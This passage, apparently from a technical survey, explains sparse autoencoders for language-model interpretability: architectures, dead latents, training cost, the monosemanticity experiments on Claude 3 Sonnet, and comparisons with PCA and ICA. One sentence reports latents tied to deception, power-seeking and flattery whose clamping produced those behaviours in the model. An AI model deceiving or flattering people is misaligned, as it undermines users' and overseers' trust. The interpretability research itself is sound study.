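The L1 penalty reduces the coefficients of features that are present as well as removing those that are not. Take one latent with exactly the right direction and a feature of strength a. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at

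f = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs the feature at strength 1/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this case to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of feature strength. Because the amount subtracted is constant, weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. At the same λ, a feature of strength 10 loses only 5%, while one below 0.5 is set to zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct the shrinkage by freezing a trained SAE's directions and learning a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but reconstruction improved by only a small part of the gain from their new architecture. They conclude that most of the new architecture's benefit comes from learning better directions. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test, keeping the same latents active and re-optimising their values. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average,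 as expected if shrinkage had made them too small, but this closed only part of the gap with TopK.

### Choosing which latents fire

The two features at 60 degrees also illustrate a problem with ReLU. Suppose the encoder uses the decoder directions and the input contains only French, at strength 1. Before any bias, the pre-activations are 1 for the French latent and 0.5 for the cooking latent, and the 0.5 is interference. A bias of −0.5 on both latents brings the cooking latent to zero but also reduces the French latent to 0.5. A threshold that sets values below 0.6 to zero and leaves larger values unchanged gives the correct values, 1 and 0. It also gives the correct code for any French strength between 0.6 and 1.2. With only two features, a different encoder matrix could cancel the interference exactly, but no matrix can do this when there are more features than dimensions.

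The newer architectures all separate the decision about whether a latent fires from the estimate of its strength. The Gated SAE, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, does so with two parallel calculations:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is a switch that is 1 or 0 for each latent, and the second sets the latent's strength. Each row of one matrix is a scaled copy of the matching row in the other, so the second calculation adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the switch's pre-activations, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. The switch has no useful gradient, so the loss also includes a term that trains these pre-activations to reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder.

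On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. The extra loss term adds 50% to the training computation, and the researchers allowed for this by giving the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. Raters also scored 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which SAE each came from. The Gated latents did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

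Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE removes the penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. But every token gets exactly k latents, no matter how complicated its context is. The SAE can also overfit to its k. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit well above k after training, reconstruction became substantially worse. Training with two values of k at once largely prevented this.

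BatchTopK, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits to Bussmann and colleagues, relaxes the fixed limit of k latents per token. It keeps the B × k largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens, so one token may use 20 latents and another 100, while the average stays at k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so that a token's code doesn't depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

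A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent. The latent outputs zᵢ if zᵢ is above θᵢ and zero otherwise, and the loss directly penalises the number of active latents. This count is flat almost everywhere as a function of the threshold, so training has to approximate its gradient from pre-activations within a narrow band around θᵢ. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that too wide a band biases the estimate and worsens reconstruction, while too narrow a band makes the estimate so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the code isn't sparse. Because its rows are shared, a Gated SAE's encoder is also mathematically a JumpReLU, and the two SAEs differ mainly in how they are trained.

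Gao and colleagues found that TopK performed best overall in their comparison, although it was close to Gated on reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs, because it had slightly outperformed the alternatives in earlier tests. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept JumpReLU but added a penalty that lets them choose L0 in advance, as TopK does. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. A second penalty on latents that fire too often eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The team says it is now less excited about basic research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on practical problems.

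### Dead latents

If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the latent always outputs zero. The ReLU then passes no gradient back to it, so the main loss can't revive it. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, a definition that also includes latents for extremely rare concepts.

Dead latents become more common as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively. The training recipe, which increases λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of steps, had left fewer than 1% dead in Anthropic's earlier runs.

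Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents. Two changes reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. First, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. Second, they added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses nearly the same loss, applying it in GPT-2 to any coordinate that has been inactive for 100 training steps.

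### How many latents, and how many at once

The researcher has to choose both the width of the dictionary and, through λ, k or a target, its L0. Anthropic published the results of three settings for an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer:

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
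| 10 | 9 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

The last column shows how much of the transformer's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 100% means the predictions get no worse, and 0% means they get as much worse as when the activations are replaced with zeros. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

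Such results don't show which L0 is correct. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into a sparse dictionary. Optimising both quantities as far as possible doesn't settle the choice either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d. *Gemma Scope 2* therefore offers SAEs with L0 targets from 10 to 150, and the choice matters because a badly chosen L0 can mix features together.

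L0 can also be unstable. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, halving the number of latents and training twice as long changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, but reduced L0 by 30%.

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, and larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder with m latents grows roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. The computation per token also grows in proportion to m, so doubling the number of latents about triples the total computation.

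### The cost of training

A small SAE takes little compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on 5 to 50 million activations from models with up to 410 million parameters, and each run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

Covering a modern model takes much more compute. *Gemma Scope* includes more than 400 SAEs for three sizes of Gemma 2, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0. Each was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, processing the 8 billion tokens used for most SAEs takes about a day. The whole project used more than 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

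Storage was a large part of the engineering. For one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes in total, roughly 200 times as much. Keeping them on disk was still worthwhile because, by the team's estimate, storing activations for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than rerunning the language model to regenerate them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters for the newer collection.

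Some of the decoder's parameters may be unnecessary. Mendoza-Smith restricted each decoder direction to a few randomly chosen coordinates of the residual stream. With seven coordinates per direction in Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned values and recovered 84% as much loss as an ordinary decoder.

### What the architecture assumes

An SAE can only represent an activation as a sum of a few directions with positive coefficients. This form is right if the model's features are additive, sparse, one-dimensional and never negative. Training still produces a dictionary when they aren't, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the assumptions hold. For instance, if a model represents the weekdays as points on a circle, the SAE will split that circle into several latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs build in assumptions of sparsity and linearity, but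 argue that an accurate and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the theory of superposition were wrong.

Gao and colleagues found a hint that the assumptions may be incomplete. Their formula for how error falls with width and training fitted the data substantially better when it included a constant amount of error that remains however much either increases. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

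Non-negativity is the easiest of the assumptions to drop. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts run in two directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and that ordinary SAEs must split each one between two latents. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. In tests on four language models, it reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. On probing and steering tasks, it also matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a method that needs labelled examples.

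However, networks in the toy models of superposition often stored two unrelated features in exactly opposite directions, as in x = a₁ − a₂. A signed latent would combine those features into one apparent concept, while a ReLU SAE could give each its own latent. Which type of latent is better depends on whether opposite directions in the residual stream represent two ends of one concept or two separate features, and we can't tell which from their geometry alone.

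## What the monosemanticity experiments found

Researchers test whether people can interpret an SAE's latents by reading the text that activates each latent, then changing the latent and observing the transformer's output. A low reconstruction error isn't enough to show this. Bricken and colleagues ran these tests in 2023 on a tiny transformer, and Templeton and colleagues ran them in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. Both models are long out of date, but much of the later research on SAEs builds on these two studies.

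### Measuring whether a latent has one meaning

The simplest check is to read the passages that activate a latent most strongly, but this can mislead because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and respond to unrelated text only at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each latent's range, from zero to its highest recorded activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them.

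A latent is specific to a concept if it fires only when the concept is present, and sensitive to it if it fires whenever the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues paid more attention to specificity, because a latent that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual sense.

Towards Monosemanticity used a rubric worth up to 14 points for human ratings. The rater proposes an interpretation of a latent, then awards up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the latent's effects on the next token fit it, and 3 for how specific it is.

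Human rating is too slow for thousands of latents. The usual substitute is automated interpretability, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023:

1. A language model reads passages marked with the latent's activations and writes a short description of what makes it fire.
2. A language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the latent's activation on every token.
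3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude both to describe each latent and to predict its activations from that description, with 540 predictions per latent. They took half of the test passages from across the latent's activation range. Without such passages, a description can score well just by distinguishing the latent's strongest activations from zero.

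Gao and colleagues point out that these scores can also reward descriptions that are too broad. In one of Bills's examples, a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" scored highly. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries because their latents are more specific. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also gives evidence that the scores reveal little about what a model has learned.

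### A transformer with one layer

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and fitted their SAEs to the activations of those neurons, not to the residual stream. In such a small model, the MLP's output goes almost directly into the next-token scores, so the researchers could calculate which tokens each latent makes more likely. They acknowledged that this simplicity also makes linear features more likely than in a deeper model.

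The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns the SAE with 4,096 latents. The researchers picked several of its latents whose concepts a simple program could recognise. For example, the program for DNA measured how much more closely a string resembled a random sequence of A, C, G and T than ordinary text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for matching latents there.

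| Latent | Correlation with the program's test | Correlation with the closest latent in the second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The latent did not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

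The low correlation for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, seems to be mostly due to the test, which also accepted hexadecimal strings even though the SAE had a separate latent for them. The SAE also had two other base64 latents, an example of splitting, since the 512-latent SAE had only one. The DNA test was too strict and rejected sequences with spaces that the DNA latent correctly detected.

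An SAE trains only on activations, not on what the transformer does with them, so a latent's effect on the output is an independent check of its interpretation. When the researchers subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held a latent at a high value while the transformer generated text, the text matched their interpretation of the latent. No single neuron could have replaced the Arabic latent, since the neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

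The researchers had chosen these latents because they were easy to test, so they also rated a random sample. One researcher, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. Claude also predicted the latents' activations better than the neurons'. In another test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

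These ratings leave out the 460 latents (of 4,096) that were dead or fired on fewer than one passage in a million. Almost none of the latents that fired this rarely were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues think they are a product of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the main results on another one-layer model, but more than half of the latents in Nanda's SAE fired very rarely. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret.

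The latents also matched their interpretations less well at low activations. One explanation is that a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature's, so other features can activate it weakly. The researchers therefore did not claim that their latents were completely monosemantic.

Another worry was that the latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the transformer had learned. As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained a new SAE on the shuffled transformer. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Shuffling removes what the transformer learned but leaves the text unchanged, so the richer latents from the original transformer seem to come from learning.

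It was less clear whether the transformer itself represents text in terms of these latents. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. The transformer might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the L1 penalty favouring one latent for the combination. But Bricken and colleagues suspected that the transformer does represent many of these combinations as units, because this allows sharper predictions than adding up two separate effects. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

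### Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues found interpretable latents in the residual streams of small models at about the same time. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model, so Templeton and colleagues tested it on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Because the residual stream is a running sum, it should also contain a whole feature that several earlier layers build up in parts.

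The largest of their three SAEs had 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent in the largest SAE fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. To measure its specificity, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored highly, while weak ones were less consistent.

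The same latent was the most active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These results are a small check on sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had no general way to measure it, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept.

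They then clamped the latent, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set it to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had based their interpretation of the latent on text that activated it, but the interpretation also predicted the effect of clamping it in conversations where it was otherwise inactive.

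Other latents were more abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other programming errors. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Claude reported an error in working code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, Claude ignored an error and gave the output the corrected code would have produced. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Clamping it made Claude give 3 as the result of code that multiplied 1 by 2.

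As in the smaller study, most latents did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In automated interpretability tests, 100 random latents also scored higher on average than 100 random neurons.

Some latents were related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and insecure code, and clamping them could produce the corresponding behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these findings. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar, so having one doesn't show that the model lies.

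### Concepts missing from the dictionary

The two studies show that many latents activate on one thing a person can describe, and that changing these latents has effects that match the description. Neither study shows that a dictionary contains everything the model represents, and Templeton and colleagues found direct evidence that theirs did not. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but in their largest SAE they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

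Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 examples of each. For all three SAEs, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of living latents. Most of the largest SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 12 million living ones, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

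The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a researcher who searched for a New York City latent would not find one.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet. In the abstract of a version they posted in May 2026, they still describe the set as incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether it faithfully captures the model's computations.

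Gao and colleagues measured how slowly larger dictionaries close the gap. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model, with up to 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. For m latents, of which k are active on each token, they fitted this formula to the error of fully trained SAEs:

FVU ≈ 0.61 k^0.26 m^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^−0.085

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. The second doesn't depend on m. The formula gives these approximate values:

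| Latents | FVU with k = 32 | FVU with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 131,072 to 16 million, removes only about 30% of the error. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the residual stream, and the last row extrapolates far beyond anything the researchers trained.

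Larger dictionaries also did better on tests other than reconstruction. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, Gao and colleagues searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally contained a better match. But when they examined random activations rather than the strongest ones, they found that a large fraction were not yet adequately monosemantic, especially in GPT-4. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this.

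### Does the model compute with the latents?

Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum pushes the model far outside its normal range. This shows that the latent's direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Removing a latent while it is active at its natural strength is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

Templeton and colleagues tested how individual latents affected Claude's completion of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, requires several steps, from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers to California to its capital. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When they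 asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

These latents would have been hard to find from their activations alone. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so a list of the most active latents can be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer.

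Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mainly represented the words of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation happened in other layers. The experiment is good evidence that Claude used these directions for this question, but it doesn't show that the latents are the basic units of its computation or that they account for most of what it does.

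Gao and colleagues tried to measure this more broadly in GPT-2 small. They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely each removal changed the scores for possible next tokens over 16 positions. The effective share of scores affected was 10 to 14%, compared with 60% when they removed a single coordinate of the residual stream. Latents therefore have more focused effects than coordinates, as one would expect if they were closer to the units the model uses.

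In their most demanding test, they described each latent by the short token patterns that made it fire, replaced its real activations with ones calculated from those patterns, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. This preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens would have. That is a modest standard, partly because simple token patterns can't describe abstract latents. But the test evaluates the explanations themselves, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstruction can give good predictions even if nobody understands any of its latents.

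### Open collections for Gemma

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on them. In 2024, *Gemma Scope* gave researchers a collection of SAEs for models they could run. Lieberum and colleagues provided separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and also covered selected layers of the 27B model. The main release contains more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, and one series doubles the width at each step so that researchers can follow how latents split.

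Human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable, and their automated scores were also similar. Architecture therefore seems to matter less for interpretability than for reconstruction. SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version, measured by how much they worsened the model's predictions. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

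Lieberum and colleagues said there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Their list of open problems included whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and how much they miss.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues extend the collection to the newer Gemma 3 models, providing SAEs for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people who want to study or steer a model's behaviour.

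The newer collection is intended more for studying how models compute. Alongside the SAEs, it includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Some span several layers, which lets researchers trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in another. An SAE on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet could not show this.

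## PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders measured side by side

The monosemanticity studies mostly compared SAE latents with individual neurons and found the latents more interpretable, but a method that takes less compute might have beaten neurons too. Other researchers have therefore compared SAEs with PCA and with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA is older than SAEs and, like PCA, returns at most d directions, but it chooses them by a different rule.

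### How ICA uses what PCA ignores

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces ICA with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In a residual stream, the strengths of the features correspond to the voices, and the coordinates correspond to the microphones.

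ICA assumes the sources are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero the other is zero, so they aren't independent. PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it can't detect this kind of dependence.

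ICA has three main steps.

1. Whitening: centre the activations, run PCA and divide each component's scores by their standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1 and no two are correlated, which leaves PCA with no reason to prefer one direction over another.
2. Rotation: turn the axes until the scores along them are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).
3. Mapping back: undo the whitening to express the new axes as directions in the residual stream. These directions don't have to be perpendicular.

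The second step works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables are, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones. Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it, as sparse features are. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

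Suppose two independent features both have excess kurtosis κ. After whitening, the score along a direction at angle θ from the first feature has variance 1 whatever the angle, but its excess kurtosis is

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This equals κ along either feature and falls to κ/2 halfway between them. In the earlier example of French and cooking, with directions 60 degrees apart and independent strengths, PCA returns the sum and difference of the two features, which lie halfway between them after whitening. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens, the PCA scores have an excess kurtosis of about 48, and ICA can raise it to 95 by rotating to the French and cooking directions.

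ICA can't recover the original features when they are correlated. Whitening makes the component scores uncorrelated, so no rotation can return two features whose strengths have a correlation of 0.5. ICA also fails when the sources are Gaussian, because the whitened activations then have the same distribution in every direction.

### Descriptions that predict activations

Cunningham and colleagues compared the methods on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 512 dimensions. They scored 150 directions per method with automated interpretability, using GPT-4 to describe each direction and GPT-3.5 to predict its activations from the description. Each score came from ten fragments of text, five chosen for strong activations and five at random.

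The SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. ICA was comparable in the next-to-last layer, and the SAE had only a minimal advantage in the last. Scores also varied widely between latents. The first five in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Part of the early lead could have come from the encoder rather than the directions. An SAE latent nearly always has a negative bias, so it fires only on fairly strong matches, while a principal component is active on everything to one side of the origin. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the largest PCA or ICA scores on each token, matching the SAE's average number of active latents. This removed only a small fraction of the difference. Dictionary size doesn't explain it either, since SAEs with fewer latents than residual stream dimensions scored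 similarly.

The lead may shrink because SAEs work less well in later layers, because the test is less suitable there, or both. Features in those layers can be more complex and are often best described by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, found evidence that the amount of context also matters. They measured how many preceding tokens each ICA component needed to respond as it did with the full text. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, and they argue that such local patterns are easier to recognise from a list of top examples.

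The comparison was also unequal because ICA converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations, while PCA used as much data as the SAE. ICA was still the best of the alternatives to the SAE. The researchers connect this to a weak pattern among the SAE latents, whose interpretability scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the kurtosis of their activations and only 0.02 with the variance, which PCA uses to rank its components.

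ICA still scored well below SAEs in a later study that gave PCA and ICA more data, matching the amount used for the SAEs. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on MLP activations from Gemma 2, using prompts about facts. In the 9B model, SAE latents had an average interpretability score of about 0.64, roughly twice that of ICA, which was again the strongest alternative. The result may not carry over to the residual stream.

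### Changing one name in a sentence

A direction can be easy to describe without being useful for locating a behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues tested how useful directions are for locating a behaviour on the indirect object identification task. In a typical prompt, Alice and Bob go to the store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Bob".

The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the activation c̄ⱼ of every latent at every token. They then ran the original prompt, where the latent's activation was cⱼ, and changed the residual stream at each token to

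x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers only a chosen set of latents. If those latents carry the identity of the second person, the model's predictions should move towards those it made for the Vanessa prompt. The researchers measured the remaining difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They repeated the procedure with principal components. For each method, a search over 50 prompts ranked the directions by how much they helped.

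At layer 11, reaching the same KL divergence took fewer latents than principal components and changed the residual stream less in total. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

PCA has an advantage when the edit includes every direction. A full set of principal components spans the whole residual stream, so swapping them all reproduces the Vanessa activations exactly. An SAE can't transfer what it fails to reconstruct, so the KL divergence for SAEs levelled off above zero, at a higher value for those with a stronger sparsity penalty. The experiment favours SAEs for finding a few directions that account for most of a change, but it covered only one simple task and did not include ICA.

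### Rebuilding an activation from 64 numbers

No k fixed directions can give a lower squared error than the top k principal components, but an SAE can use different directions for each token. Delisle and Tan measured how much this helps in the middle layers of nine models. Their SAEs had 4d latents, with 64 active on each token. They scored only the error outside PC1, because PC1 holds so much of the variance that including it would hide errors in the other directions.

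The comparison used two versions of PCA. Fixed PCA rebuilds every token from the same 64 components, PC2 through PC65. Adaptive PCA computes each token's scores on all the components and keeps the 64 components with the largest squared scores.

Adaptive PCA is a fairer baseline than fixed PCA because, like an SAE, it can use different directions for each input. An SAE could beat fixed PCA through this flexibility alone, even if its directions were no better. Adaptive PCA also selects the best of its directions for reconstructing each input, which an SAE's encoder isn't guaranteed to do. Principal components are perpendicular, so the squared error is the sum of the squared scores left out, and keeping the largest scores minimises it.

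| Model | Dimensions | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
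| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The last three columns give the fraction of variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained. Being able to choose components closes 45% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE in GPT-2, but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest of the gap comes from the SAE's dictionary.

The SAE's dictionary is larger than PCA's as well as differently trained. GPT-2's 768 principal components can have positive or negative scores, so they correspond to 1,536 one-sided directions, compared with 3,072 latents in the SAE. In a separate experiment, Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs at half the usual width, with 1,536 latents. These left 0.18 of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about half as much as adaptive PCA did. Size therefore accounts for little of the SAE's advantage in GPT-2.

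The table slightly understates the SAEs' lead, because PCA could use all 64 coefficients outside PC1, while the SAEs also had to reconstruct PC1. This matters most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the lead looks smallest. For that model, an SAE trained with PC1 removed left 0.21 unexplained, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary SAE.

### Picking out a concept with a few coordinates

Liu and Han argue that earlier studies underestimated ICA because they fitted it badly. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard implementation from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library. On language model activations, a few tokens with very long vectors can distort the fit. The usual stopping rule also requires every component to converge, so a few unstable components can make the fit fail for a whole layer.

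They changed the standard procedure by scaling every activation to length one before centring, accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and halving the number of components and trying again if fewer had. On a million GPT-2 activations, the standard procedure succeeded in two of the 12 layers, and the first two changes raised this to ten. However, scaling discards the length of each activation and any information the model stores there.

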